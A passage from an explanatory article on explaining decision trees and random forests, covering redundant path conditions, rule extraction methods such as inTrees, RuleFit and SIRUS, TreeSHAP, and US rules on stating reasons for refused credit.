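| Reoffending (COMPAS) | OSDT | 5 | 60% | 33% |
| Tic-tac-toe | OSDT | 8 | 75% | 43% |
| Monk2 (artificial data) | GOSDT | 9 | 55% | 31% |

The loan tree is typical of these small trees, with redundant conditions in three of its five rules. One path in the tic-tac-toe tree tests five squares, but an X in the top-right corner and another in the bottom-right already determine the prediction. Optimizing the tree doesn't prevent this, because the penalty applies to the number of leaves and not to unnecessary conditions on a path.

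On the lending data, the redundant paths covered 80% of all possible combinations of feature values. The share of borrowers who would receive a redundant explanation may differ, because real borrowers are not spread evenly over those combinations. The results for handwritten digits show that redundancy is not inevitable, even in a tree with 61 paths.

Deeper trees had much longer paths. On a thyroid data set, ITI produced a path with 40 tests for which the sufficient reasons had only five or six features. Part of this difference arises because the data have only 21 features, so the path must test some of them more than once. Merging the tests on the same feature would shorten the path without a search for a sufficient reason.

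Removing the redundancy took an average of 0.06 seconds per Interpretable AI tree, compared with 70 seconds to train it. A lender that already uses a tree therefore has no financial reason to show applicants the unedited path.

The edited rule can keep the tree's thresholds. In one tree for predicting reoffending, a person aged 20 with two earlier offences and no juvenile crimes reaches a leaf that predicts reoffending, and the juvenile record is redundant. The reason could be stated using the person's own values, as "two earlier offences and aged 20". Izza and colleagues prefer to use the conditions from the path, which give "two or three earlier offences and aged 25 or under" and show more about where the boundaries are.

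### Whether a tree explains itself

In 2019, Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for models such as small trees in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argued that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the black box everywhere could replace it. An interpretable model provides its own explanation, which is faithful to what the model computes. She therefore wanted developers to use interpretable models from the start for decisions such as bail or parole.

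Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means succinct explanations. Marques-Silva went further in 2023 and called intrinsic interpretability a myth, but he chose to equate interpretability with short, irreducible explanations. Rudin's main argument is about faithfulness, and a path with redundant conditions can still be faithful.

The path is an exact record of the computation, and an auditor who wants to check that the software applied the right rule needs all of it. However, the path depends on which of several equivalent trees the lender uses. A tree that tested arrears first could make the same decision for every possible applicant using four leaves instead of five, and the first applicant's path would then contain only one condition. The income test on her original path therefore doesn't show that the decision depended on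 her income.

Rudin and her co-workers have since accepted this point. In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), with Rudin as senior author, write that trees can be misleading because each one also implies a particular order of evaluation. They collected all the trees that were nearly as good as the best one on the COMPAS reoffending data, about 12,800 on average. Only about 2,100 of these differed in their predictions.

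Their solution is to rewrite the tree as the shortest equivalent list of conditions. For the loan tree, the result is:

- Refuse if there are arrears, or if income is low and employment is short.
- Approve if there are no arrears and either income is high or employment is long.

These two lines contain no redundant conditions and cover every applicant. They also work when information is missing. If the lender doesn't know an applicant's income, it cannot get past the root of the original tree, but it can use the rewritten rules to refuse him if he has arrears. The shortest list may still leave out a valid reason, so McTavish and colleagues also compute a longer version that includes every sufficient reason.

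Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, show that this rewriting takes exponential time and memory for some trees. They also show that a program can find sufficient reasons, handle missing values and compare trees in polynomial time by working on the tree directly. McTavish and colleagues had argued that their rewriting method is fast enough for trees with few leaves, which are the ones people can read. The difference in time and memory hardly matters for a tree the size of the loan tree, and the rewritten version lets a compliance officer read the whole policy at once.

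*ReasonX* (2026), which describes a system for querying explanations, raises a different objection to sufficient reasons. They assume that every feature of a case is specified, but users often want to ask about a partial case, such as any applicant with a low income and long employment. The loan tree refuses some of these applicants and approves others, so there is no single prediction to explain. *ReasonX* also says that sufficient reasons are generally intractable to compute and practical only for some kinds of decision tree. That is too pessimistic for ordinary trees that test one feature at a time, where computing one reason takes a fraction of a second.

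The two sides now disagree mainly about the word "interpretable". Izza and colleagues themselves suggest that the term is justified for trees because a program can efficiently compute rigorous explanations from them. This supports Rudin's practical advice to choose a tree over a black box, although a lender should still remove the redundant conditions from the path before showing it to an applicant.

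### Combinations that never occur

A sufficient reason has to hold for every combination of feature values, including impossible ones such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. If arrears determine the outcome for every conceivable applicant, they also determine it for every real one. A condition that is redundant over all combinations therefore stays redundant when the impossible ones are excluded, and some necessary conditions can become redundant as well.

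Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, prove in general that leaving the model undefined on impossible inputs gives reasons that are never longer than the usual ones and sometimes shorter. Suppose a lender classed an income as high only after the applicant had spent a long time in the job. High income with short employment would then be impossible. An applicant refused under rule 1 would normally have the reason "low income and short employment", but under this constraint short employment is enough, because it implies a low income.

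The path therefore remains redundant despite the objection. It implies that ordinary sufficient reasons, too, can contain conditions that are unnecessary for every real applicant, so the measurements by Izza and colleagues may understate the redundancy. Izza and colleagues show how to add if-then constraints of this kind to one of their algorithms while keeping its running time polynomial.

*Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (2026) uses the same definition as before but lets x range only over the inputs that satisfy the constraints. It defines a decision as fair if a fair explanation for it exists, and examines what happens when the constraints are ignored. Constraints matter because they can create a sufficient reason that omits a protected feature. If only women can have a certain entry in their employment record, a reason that cites the entry implies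 that the applicant is a woman without mentioning sex, and an auditor who looked only for the word "sex" would miss this.

Strict constraints also leave out combinations that are possible but rare. Marques-Silva's 2024 paper gives an equivalent probabilistic definition, in which a set of features is sufficient if fixing those features keeps the prediction the same with probability 1. A lender could lower this threshold to 0.95 and estimate the probability from its own applicants, which would give unusual combinations little weight. The paper itself instead assumes that all combinations are equally likely. A reason that holds for 95% of similar applicants may still be false for the person who receives it.

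Even a strict constraint may stop being true. If the lender began to count high incomes from the first month of a new job, "short employment" would no longer be a sufficient reason for refusal, even though the tree had not changed.

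## Reducing a random forest to a short list of rules

A random forest usually predicts better than a single tree, but it has no single decision path to show an applicant. A forest of 500 trees with 50 leaves each contains 25,000 full paths from root to leaf. Cutting a path short at an inner node also gives a rule, and each tree has 48 inner nodes below its root, which brings the total to 49,000 candidate rules. A program can list them in seconds, but there are about 10³⁷ ways to choose ten rules even from the full paths alone. Extraction methods therefore differ mainly in how they select rules.

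Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, compared 12 ways of summarizing a forest of 500 trees, using 67 public data sets and 11 simulated problems. Four produce rules, and the others produce a single tree or a linear model, usually by fitting it to the forest's predictions. No method did best on every measure, and how each one selects its rules explains much of the difference.

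### Pruning and ordering paths with inTrees

The inTrees method, which Deng introduced in *Interpreting Tree Ensembles with inTrees* (2014), collects the paths of every tree in the forest and treats each path as a rule. It keeps the rule's conditions but can discard the outcome at the leaf, because each tree is trained on only part of the training data. The new outcome is the most common one among all training cases that satisfy the conditions. inTrees then measures each rule's error (the share of those cases it gets wrong), coverage (the share of all cases that satisfy it) and length (the number of conditions).

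Next, it tries to shorten each rule. If E₀ is the rule's error and E₋ᵢ is its error without condition i, then

decay = (E₋ᵢ − E₀) / max(E₀, s)

where s is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the decay is below a threshold such as 0.05, inTrees drops the condition.

Rule 2 of the loan tree refuses applicants with low income, long employment and arrears. It covers 5 of the 100 past applicants and makes no errors. Without the arrears condition, it would cover 10 applicants and be wrong about 5, so inTrees keeps that condition. inTrees removes the employment condition, which extends the rule to 15 applicants, and then the income condition, which extends it to all 20 applicants with arrears. Neither removal adds errors. The pruned rule is "if there are arrears, refuse", which matches the sufficient reason.

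Pruning does not always give a sufficient reason, because inTrees checks only recorded cases and tolerates small increases in error. In one of Deng's examples, dropping a condition raises the error from 0.100 to 0.104. The decay, or relative increase in error, is 0.04, which is small enough for inTrees to drop the condition.

To build the final list, inTrees picks the rule with the lowest error, breaking ties by higher coverage and then by shorter length. It removes the cases which that rule covers, recalculates the errors on the remaining cases and picks again. In each round, the candidates include a default rule that predicts the most common remaining outcome, and the list ends when inTrees picks the default. Starting from the five paths of the loan tree, it produces this list:

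1. If income is high and there are no arrears, approve (45 applicants).
2. Otherwise, if income is low and employment is short, refuse (40).
3. Otherwise, if there are arrears, refuse (10).
4. Otherwise, approve (5).

The list makes the same decisions as the tree and can mislead an applicant in the same way, because rule 2 doesn't mention arrears even if she has them. The default rule gives no reason, which matters more when the default is a refusal.

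Deng compared inTrees rule lists, each taken from a forest of 100 trees, with a standard decision tree on 20 public data sets. The lists' error rates were significantly lower on 13 data sets and higher on 5. On tic-tac-toe positions, the error rate was 0.2% for the list and 9.4% for the tree, and on German credit data it was 28.6% for the list and 27.4% for the tree. Deng did not compare the lists with the forests, so these results don't show how closely the lists match them.

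### Rules as terms in a regression

An ordered list applies one rule to each case. RuleFit, which Friedman and Popescu published in 2008, lets several rules contribute to the same prediction. It turns each path into a new feature r, which is 1 if a case satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise, and fits a linear model to these features and the original ones. For a numeric outcome y, it solves

minimize Σᵢ (yᵢ − b₀ − Σₖ aₖrₖ(xᵢ) − Σⱼ bⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ(Σₖ |aₖ| + Σⱼ |bⱼ|)

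The second part, known as the LASSO penalty, sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and a larger λ generally leaves fewer rules. For yes-or-no outcomes, the weighted sum gives the log-odds. Suppose the log-odds of refusal start at −1.5, and that arrears add 2.0 and a low income combined with short employment adds 1.2. An applicant with arrears alone has a 62% chance of refusal, and one who satisfies both rules has an 85% chance.

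RuleFit can drop a rule but cannot shorten it, so a forest of deep trees produces long rules. Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025), in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, control the number and length of the rules together. Their method can end a rule at any node of any tree, and it solves

minimize ½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ wⱼmⱼ(xᵢ))² + (1/2γ) Σⱼ wⱼ²
subject to Σⱼ cⱼzⱼ ≤ K

Here yᵢ is the outcome for case i minus the average outcome, and mⱼ(xᵢ) is the average outcome at node j if case i reaches that node and 0 otherwise. The rule that ends at node j has weight wⱼ, and zⱼ is 1 if the method selects it. Unselected rules have no weight, and selecting a node excludes every node below it. K limits the total size of the selected rules, and cⱼ is the amount rule j counts toward that limit. If every rule counts as 1, K is the maximum number of rules. If each condition counts as 1, a limit of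 10 allows ten rules with one condition each or two rules with five.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 25 data sets with numeric outcomes, extracting 10 to 25 rules from boosted ensembles. They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a model explains. The method's R² was higher than that of FIRE, the best competing extraction method, by about 8% for trees of depth 3, 20% for depth 5 and 50% for depth 7. These are relative gains, so 50% could mean an increase from 0.30 to 0.45. The gain increases with depth, as one would expect if it comes from shortening rules. The tests used a fast approximate algorithm, which lacks the theoretical guarantees of the exact one.

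With ten rules, the median loss of R² relative to the full ensemble was around 10%. For household incomes in an American survey, a single tree with four rules had an R² of 0.28, an ensemble with 32,000 rules had 0.55, and ten rules extracted from that ensemble had 0.50.

Liu and colleagues also predicted how long patients stay in intensive care, using 21,023 admissions from MIMIC-III. Ten rules had an R² of 0.31, compared with 0.32 for an ensemble of 1,000 trees and 0.21 for a single tree. They presented the rules as a scorecard, in which a doctor starts with the average stay and adds or subtracts days for each rule the patient satisfies.

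Four of the ten rules use a feature that appears to count the patient's different ICD-9 diagnoses. If the feature comes from the billing codes, which do not exist until after discharge, doctors could not use the scorecard on the first day. Its accuracy would also be partly illusory, because a longer stay gives more time for diagnoses to accumulate. Someone reading ten rules can notice this problem, but would probably miss it in an ensemble of 1,000 trees. Deng gives this kind of debugging as one reason to extract rules.

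### Why learned trees change and which rules SIRUS keeps

Removing one of the 699 cases changed the structure of the breast-cancer tree in the LMU Munich slides. Such changes happen because two features are often almost equally good for a split, and every later test depends on which one the algorithm picks. Suppose the lender had no data on income. The tree would then test arrears first, because the average impurity after that split is 0.375, compared with 0.380 for time in the job. If the lender had approved one of the 20 applicants with arrears, the impurity would be 0.394 for arrears and at most 0.388 for time in the job. Every path would then start with time in the job instead of arrears.

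Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2019), in *SIRUS*, use a forest to find rules that survive such changes. SIRUS allows only nine cut points for each numeric feature, which divide the training data into ten groups of equal size. Otherwise two trees would hardly ever split at exactly the same income, and few rules would recur. It then grows a forest and computes the frequency of each path P, including paths that end at inner nodes:

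p(P) = number of trees that contain P / number of trees

SIRUS keeps the paths whose frequency exceeds a threshold p₀. It then removes any rule that adds no information to the more frequent ones. For example, "arrears" and "no arrears" come from the same split, so it keeps only one of them. It averages the remaining rules' outputs to make a prediction. SIRUS stops growing trees when a second run on the same data would select 95% of the same rules on average, which typically takes about ten times the usual 500 trees.

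SIRUS produced seven rules from data on 887 Titanic passengers. One rule gives a survival rate of 95% for women in first or second class and 25% for everyone else. Each rule gives an output for every passenger, including those who don't meet its conditions, and SIRUS averages the seven outputs. These averages ranked the passengers well, with an AUC of 0.83, close to a random forest's 0.87. But they are poor estimates of probability. For a woman in first class with an expensive ticket and no parents or children aboard, the average is 64%, although 95% of the women in the first two classes survived.

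To measure stability, Bénard and colleagues compare two lists of rules, A and B, using the Dice-Sorensen index:

stability = 2 × number of shared rules / (rules in A + rules in B)

Two lists of 20 rules that share 13 have a stability of 0.65. Ideally the lists would come from independent samples, but for real data Bénard and colleagues used the training sets of a ten-fold cross-validation. The table shows their results for the German credit data, which cover 1,000 borrowers. Node Harvest gives weights to overlapping rules, and Bayesian Rule List builds an ordered list from frequent combinations of feature values.

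| Model | Rules | Stability | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Rule List | 4 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| CART | 18 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| SIRUS | 20 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Node Harvest | 33 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| RuleFit | 33 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Random forest | – | – | 0.80 |

RuleFit was the most accurate of the rule models, but any two of its lists shared about a quarter of their rules. SIRUS was nearly three times as stable, and its AUC was only 0.02 lower. The shortest list was neither accurate nor stable. Over 19 data sets, RuleFit ranked first on accuracy and SIRUS first on stability. *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction* (2020) extends SIRUS to numeric outcomes and reports that it also produces shorter and more stable lists there than other rule algorithms, with comparable accuracy.

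Single trees can be stable. On congressional voting records, CART produced the same two rules in every fold, probably because one vote separated the two parties almost completely.

### One tree that matches the forest exactly

Born-again trees, which Vidal and Schiffer introduced in 2020, put exact agreement with the forest ahead of brevity. The method searches for the smallest single tree that gives the same prediction as the forest for every possible input. It works on regions of the feature space bounded by the forest's own cut points. If the forest gives the same prediction throughout a region R, then depth(R) = 0. Otherwise

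depth(R) = 1 + minimum over all splits of max(depth(left part), depth(right part))

The algorithm solves small regions first and reuses the results for larger ones. Minimizing the number of leaves works in a similar way.

Suppose each of a forest's three trees votes to refuse on a different fact: arrears, short employment or low income. The forest refuses anyone with at least two of these. The smallest equivalent tree has six leaves. It can test arrears, then employment, then income if the first two votes are split. Its paths can still contain redundant conditions.

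Matching a forest exactly can require an enormous tree. Suppose each of 21 trees checks for a different warning sign, and votes to refuse if it is present and to approve if it is absent. The forest has only 42 leaves, but the smallest single tree that reproduces its majority vote has 705,432. Half of those leaves are refusals, one for each of the 352,716 possible combinations of 11 warning signs, and the other half are approvals, one for each combination of 11 absent signs. Forests whose trees share features may be easier to merge, but this example shows why a short list of rules usually has to allow some disagreement with the forest. *Making Tree Ensembles Interpretable* (2016) instead seeks the simplest model that is "essentially equivalent" to the ensemble, and uses Bayesian model selection to decide how many regions to keep.

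High accuracy does not guarantee high fidelity. Suppose a forest classifies 90% of applicants correctly and a rule list classifies 88% correctly. If the list makes all of the forest's mistakes and misclassifies another 2% of applicants, the two agree on 98% of applicants. If they never make a mistake on the same applicant, they agree on only 78%. Likewise, the ten rules and the ensemble could predict different lengths of stay for the same intensive care patient, even though their R² values are 0.31 and 0.32.

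A lender that keeps using the forest needs rules with high fidelity to it, because the forest makes the decisions. If the lender replaces the forest with the rules, as the Wuhan team replaced its ensemble with a small tree, the rules only have to predict repayment well.

### How the twelve methods compared

Mairhöfer and colleagues measured how closely each summary agreed with the forest and how accurately it predicted the true outcomes. Of their public data sets, 28 had numeric outcomes and 39 had categorical ones. They also compared the features in each summary with those in the forest's trees, and counted the splits, conditions or coefficients in each summary. For most methods, they aimed to limit this count to about nine.

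On the classification data sets, inTrees had the best average rank for both accuracy and agreement with the forest. Its agreement was high even though it selects rules by their error on the true outcomes and never checks them against the forest's predictions. The rules and the forest probably agreed because both had learned the same strong patterns.

On numeric outcomes, SLIM came closest to the forest on 23 of the 28 data sets. SLIM builds a small tree with a separate linear model in each leaf, so its output is not a list of rules, and counting its splits leaves out the coefficients. RuleFit and inTrees were the least accurate, but the set-up may have put inTrees at a disadvantage. Mairhöfer and colleagues replaced its usual rule selection with a ranking by training error and kept the top rules up to the size limit. Rules with very low error tend to cover few cases, so the default prediction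 probably had to handle many of the others.

The simulations also showed which features each method used. In one of them, only 8 of the 100 features affected the outcome. The table gives the typical number of relevant and irrelevant features in each summary.

| Method | Relevant features used (of 8) | Irrelevant features used (of 92) |
|---|---|---|
| Node Harvest | 7 | 0 |
| SIRUS | 6 | 0 |
| RuleFit | 5 | 0 |
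| Linear model | 8 | 22 |
| Most representative tree | 8 | 92 |

The most representative tree is the one in the forest with the smallest average distance to all the others. It had up to 671 splits and used every irrelevant feature, but it matched the forest's use of features better than any other method did. The forest also splits on irrelevant features, so a faithful description has to include them. The shorter rule lists are a better guide to what affects the outcome than to what the forest uses. The most representative tree was also the worst at reproducing the forest's predictions, because a single tree is a poor approximation of the average of 500.

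In this comparison, SIRUS, Node Harvest and RuleFit each grew new trees on the forest's predictions without inspecting the forest itself, which makes them model-agnostic as used here. Only inTrees and the two methods that look for a representative tree used the forest's own splits. One of those two, ART, which builds a new tree to resemble the forest, gave the most compact summaries, with three or four splits in the numeric simulations. RuleFit showed high fidelity without faithfulness in a simulation where the outcome depended on exactly one of two conditions being true. It reproduced the forest's predictions best, but the features it used bore little resemblance to those the forest used.

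Software problems leave gaps in the rankings. Node Harvest produced results for only 13 of the 28 numeric data sets, and RuleFit exceeded the 24-hour limit on the two largest. Mairhöfer and colleagues left SIRUS out of the classification tests because its software accepts only two classes coded as numbers, and just three data sets met that requirement. They also used recommended or default settings instead of tuning them to each data set, which could have changed the ranks.

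### Retraining and use in production

A lender that retrains its forest has to extract the rules again, and compliance staff have to review any new ones. With RuleFit or Node Harvest, the list can change even when the data stay the same, because both grow their trees partly at random. SIRUS has a stability of 0.66 on the German credit data, meaning that about 7 of its 20 rules differ from one training set to another. Any two of these training sets share eight ninths of their cases, so a list trained on a new year's applicants would probably differ more. The comparison by Mairhöfer and colleagues doesn't cover the stability of explanations, which they left to future work.

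Bénard and colleagues prove that, with enough data, SIRUS will almost certainly select the same rules from two independent samples of the same population. This guarantee does not apply if a recession changes who applies for loans, and the rules ought to change then. SIRUS also identifies a rule by the position of its cut point, not its value. If incomes rise, the fourth cut point might move from €28,000 to €31,000, and the stability index would count the rule as unchanged even though some applicants would now fall on the other side of the cut point.

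Bénard and colleagues, two of whom worked at the aerospace group Safran, give the casting and forging of engine parts as an example of manufacturing where engineers need stable rules. They tested SIRUS on SECOM, a public data set from a semiconductor factory with 590 measurements on each of 1,567 units, of which 104 failed testing. SIRUS produced six rules with an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.71 for a random forest and 0.52 for a CART tree. One rule gives a failure rate of 16.6% when measurement 60 is 5.51 or higher, and 4.2% when it is lower.

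Most units above that threshold still passed, so the rule is more useful for deciding which part of the process to investigate than for rejecting individual units. The rule also does not show that lowering the measurement would prevent failures. The case study analyses recorded data and is not evidence that a factory used the rules. The tests by Deng, Liu and colleagues, and Mairhöfer and colleagues also used public or simulated data.

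Software maintenance is another obstacle to using these methods in production. CRAN, the main repository for R packages, removed Node Harvest in 2022 and both inTrees and SIRUS in January 2026, after problems went unresolved. Mairhöfer and colleagues had to install archived versions and adapt the inTrees code to work with their forests. A company that relied on one of these packages would have to maintain the code itself.

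## Reasons for refusing credit under US and EU law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a federal law against discrimination in lending, requires lenders to be able to tell refused applicants why they were refused. Regulation B sets out the details. According to Cohen's *Lenders that turn down a credit application must say so*, the lender has 30 days from a completed application to send a written notice, which must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them within 60 days. Saying only that she failed to meet the lender's internal standards or fell short of a qualifying score is not enough.

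One purpose of the notice is to expose mistakes. According to *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, notices are part of a wider framework that gives consumers recourse against decisions based on inaccurate data. If an applicant's file includes someone else's missed repayment, she is unlikely to get it corrected unless the notice mentions missed repayments.

### Which reasons count as the principal ones

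The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the federal agency that writes Regulation B. Its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the lender to disclose the principal reasons for refusing credit. It sets no fixed number but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. If the lender uses a scoring system, the reasons must relate only to factors that the system scored. The lender can't omit a principal reason, such as "age of automobile", because its connection with creditworthiness looks odd. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can list "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

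A credit bureau's list of reasons for a low credit score does not satisfy this duty. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires lenders to pass on up to four or five of these reasons, but they explain the bureau's score, not the lender's decision.

The commentary accepts two ways of choosing reasons from a scorecard, a model that gives points for each factor and adds them up. Both pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average, either that of all applicants or that of applicants whose total was at or just above the pass mark. The choice of average can change the reasons, as a hypothetical applicant shows.

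| Factor | Her points | Average, all applicants | Average, just passed | Shortfall, all | Shortfall, just passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 45 | 32 | 25 | 12 |
| Time in job | 15 | 30 | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| Repayment record | 40 | 45 | 43 | 5 | 3 |

The applicant lost the most points on income when compared with the average for all applicants, but on time in her job when compared with the average for those who just passed. A lender may use either average, or any other method that gives substantially similar results, so two lenders with the same scorecard can lawfully give her different reasons for refusing credit.

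### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB once issued guidance on credit decisions based on complex algorithms. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that a lender must give specific and accurate reasons however complicated its model is. Circular 2023-03 (CFPB, 2023) stated that lenders could not simply tick a box on the CFPB's sample forms when none of the printed reasons accurately described the decision.

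The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025, when the agency dropped many of its guidance documents. According to the notice quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the withdrawal is "not necessarily final", but the Bureau should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime.

The practical effect on the duty to give reasons is limited, because ECOA, Regulation B and the commentary are still in force. The commentary has no exception for models that are hard to interpret, so a lender that can't identify which factors its model scored against an applicant can't comply with the commentary. The changes to Regulation B that took effect on July 21, 2026 don't alter the duty either. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three: the end of liability for disparate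 impact, a narrower ban on discouraging applicants, and new conditions for special-purpose credit programs.

Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that the CFPB issued Circular 2026-03 on May 5, 2026, with much the same message as Circular 2022-03. The two circulars' numbers and descriptions are so similar that the report may be mistaken. A lender should find the 2026 circular itself before relying on it.

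### How TreeSHAP divides a refusal among the features

The points on a scorecard show directly what each factor contributed. Boosted trees have no such points, because the effect of one feature depends on the others. TreeSHAP, which Scott Lundberg and colleagues introduced in 2018, calculates each feature's contribution to a boosted-tree prediction using Shapley values, the game-theory method behind SHAP.

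Let v(S) be the model's average prediction when the features in a set S have the applicant's values and the rest are unknown. With n features in total, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The factor in front is the chance that exactly the features in S come before i when all the features are put in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the prediction when feature i becomes known.

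The loan tree refuses anyone with arrears, and anyone with both a low income and a short time in the job. Suppose that half of all applicants have a low income, half have been in their job a short time, a fifth have arrears, and all three are independent. The average refusal rate is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. The tree predicts 1 (refusal) for the applicant with a low income, ten years in her job and a missed repayment, so the explanation has to account for a difference of 0.6 from the average.

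Learning her income first raises her chance of refusal from 0.4 to 0.6. Then learning of her long employment lowers it to 0.2, because only arrears could still lead to a refusal. Finally, learning of her arrears raises it to 1. The table gives the changes for all six orders.

| Order in which the facts become known | Arrears | Income | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrears, income, employment | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
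| Arrears, employment, income | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Income, arrears, employment | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Income, employment, arrears | 0.8 | 0.2 | -0.4 |
| Employment, arrears, income | 0.8 | 0 | -0.2 |
| Employment, income, arrears | 0.8 | 0 | -0.2 |
| Average | 0.667 | 0.067 | -0.133 |

The averages add up to 0.6, as Shapley values always do.

A real model has too many sets of features to list, since 50 features have about 1.1 quadrillion subsets. TreeSHAP avoids this by working through the leaves. Whether a case reaches a leaf depends only on the features tested on the path to it, so the chance of reaching it is found by multiplying one factor for each of those features. The factor for a known feature is 1 if the applicant passes the test and 0 if she fails. For an unknown feature, it is the share of applicants who pass. If only the arrears are known, the chances of reaching the three refusing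 leaves are 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for rule 1, 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 for rule 2 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for rule 4. These sum to v(arrears) = 1.

As it moves down a path, the program keeps one running total for each possible number of known features, instead of one for each combination. The work for a tree grows with the number of leaves times the square of the depth. For 500 trees with 32 leaves and a depth of 5, that is about 400,000 steps. The Shapley values for a sum of trees are the sums of each tree's values, so the program can treat each tree separately and add the results. Boosted trees for yes-or-no outcomes add up log-odds, so the contributions are usually in log-odds too.

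For an additive scorecard, each factor's Shapley value is the applicant's points minus the comparison group's average points, which is the shortfall that the commentary uses. This is the best argument that TreeSHAP is one of the methods the commentary accepts, although the commentary describes scorecards and doesn't settle what counts as "substantially similar" for a model with interactions.

### From contributions to reason codes

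To turn the contributions into a notice, a lender's software drops the features that lowered the applicant's risk, adds up the contributions of features that describe the same thing, and ranks the results. It then translates the highest-ranking items into standard phrases, called reason codes, and prints up to four of them.

The notice for this applicant would give arrears as the main reason and income as the second. But her arrears alone are enough for a refusal, so raising her income would not change the decision. Income has a positive value only because it matters in orders where it is added while the other facts are still unknown, and the lender knew all three facts when it decided.

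The commentary would probably allow the lender to list income, since its own methods identify where an applicant fell below average, not what would have reversed the decision. But listing income on the notice could mislead the applicant about what to change. The lender could avoid this by setting a minimum contribution for each listed reason, which could exclude income because it contributes only a tenth as much as arrears. The lender could also check for sufficient reasons before printing the list.

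A programming mistake can do more harm. If the software ranks contributions by size and ignores their sign, employment (-0.133) comes ahead of income (0.067). The notice would then list "length of employment" as a reason for refusing someone whose ten years in the job counted in her favour. The commentary doesn't require the notice to state whether a factor counted for or against her, so she could not detect the mistake.

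Under the commentary's stricter rule for automatic denials, the lender must disclose any negative factor, such as a bankruptcy, that leads to refusal by itself. In the loan tree, arrears lead to refusal by themselves, although nobody programmed that rule. In a large ensemble, the lender may not know that such a factor exists. A ranking by Shapley value doesn't reveal it, because a factor with a value of 0.667 could lead to refusal by itself or only in combination with others.

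### The comparison group and correlated features

Assuming that the features are independent made the arithmetic simple, but they are correlated in the 100 past applications used to train the loan tree. Of the 50 applicants with low incomes, 40 had been in their jobs a short time, compared with 20 of the 50 with high incomes. When features are correlated, v(S) depends on how the program fills in the features outside S. The table shows five results for the same applicant and the same decisions.

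| How the unknown features are filled in | Arrears | Income | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values from all 100 applicants | 0.620 | 0.060 | -0.180 |
| Values from the 50 approved applicants | 0.940 | 0.120 | -0.060 |
| Values from applicants who share the known facts | 0.483 | 0.183 | -0.167 |
| Branch counts in the five-leaf tree | 0.467 | 0.167 | -0.133 |
| Branch counts in an equivalent four-leaf tree | 0.586 | 0.129 | -0.214 |

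In the first two rows, the program replaces the unknown values with those of real applicants, regardless of the known values. Changing the comparison group from all applicants to approved ones doubles income's contribution. It also raises the total to be explained from 0.5 to 1, because the starting point is the comparison group's refusal rate.

The third row uses only people who match the applicant on the known facts, and the value assigned to income is three times the original. When only her low income is known, the matching applicants are mostly people who had been in their jobs a short time, and the lender had refused 90% of them. Part of the value assigned to her income therefore reflects the effect of short employment, even though she has not been in her job a short time.

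The third method can also assign importance to a feature that the model never uses. Suppose the lender's files record a late fee for exactly those applicants who have arrears. The tree ignores the fee, but the third method would divide the importance equally between the fee and the arrears. A notice that listed the late fee would break the rule that reasons must relate only to factors actually scored. Replacing values without regard to correlation fits the US rule better because it gives an unused feature an importance of exactly 0, but it also tests the model on some combinations of values that no applicant could have.

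The last two rows use the version of TreeSHAP that the SHAP software runs when the user supplies no comparison data. It follows both branches at an unknown feature and weights them by how many training cases went each way. The four-leaf tree, which tests arrears first, makes the same decisions as the five-leaf tree, but the contributions differ, so this explanation depends partly on the order in which the tree tests the features. A lender can avoid this problem by supplying a comparison group.

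Arrears come first in all five rows. The ranking is less secure for an applicant with no arrears whose refusal required both a low income and a short time in the job. The refusal depended equally on these two facts, but the one that is rarer among the applicants used for comparison contributes more. Against the 100 past applicants, income contributes 0.335 and employment 0.220. At a lender where 70% of applicants have low incomes, 30% have been in their jobs a short time and 20% have arrears, all independently, the same tree gives 0.179 for income and 0.539 for employment.

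Correlation also affects features that the model does use. Suppose a model includes both this month's credit-card balance and the six-month average. If they contribute 0.15 each and a short credit history contributes 0.20, the notice lists credit history first. Adding the two card features together gives 0.30 and puts card balances first. Both orders are arithmetically correct, so the reasons depend on how the lender's staff grouped the features before anyone applied.

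### Testing the reasons

Several companies sell software that derives reasons from lending models. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre, worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford to compare such tools in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023). They applied tools from seven companies (Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI) and several open-source tools to the same range of underwriting models, which were built for the study. They evaluated fidelity, which here means something close to faithfulness, and consistency, which is whether different tools give the same answer about the same model.

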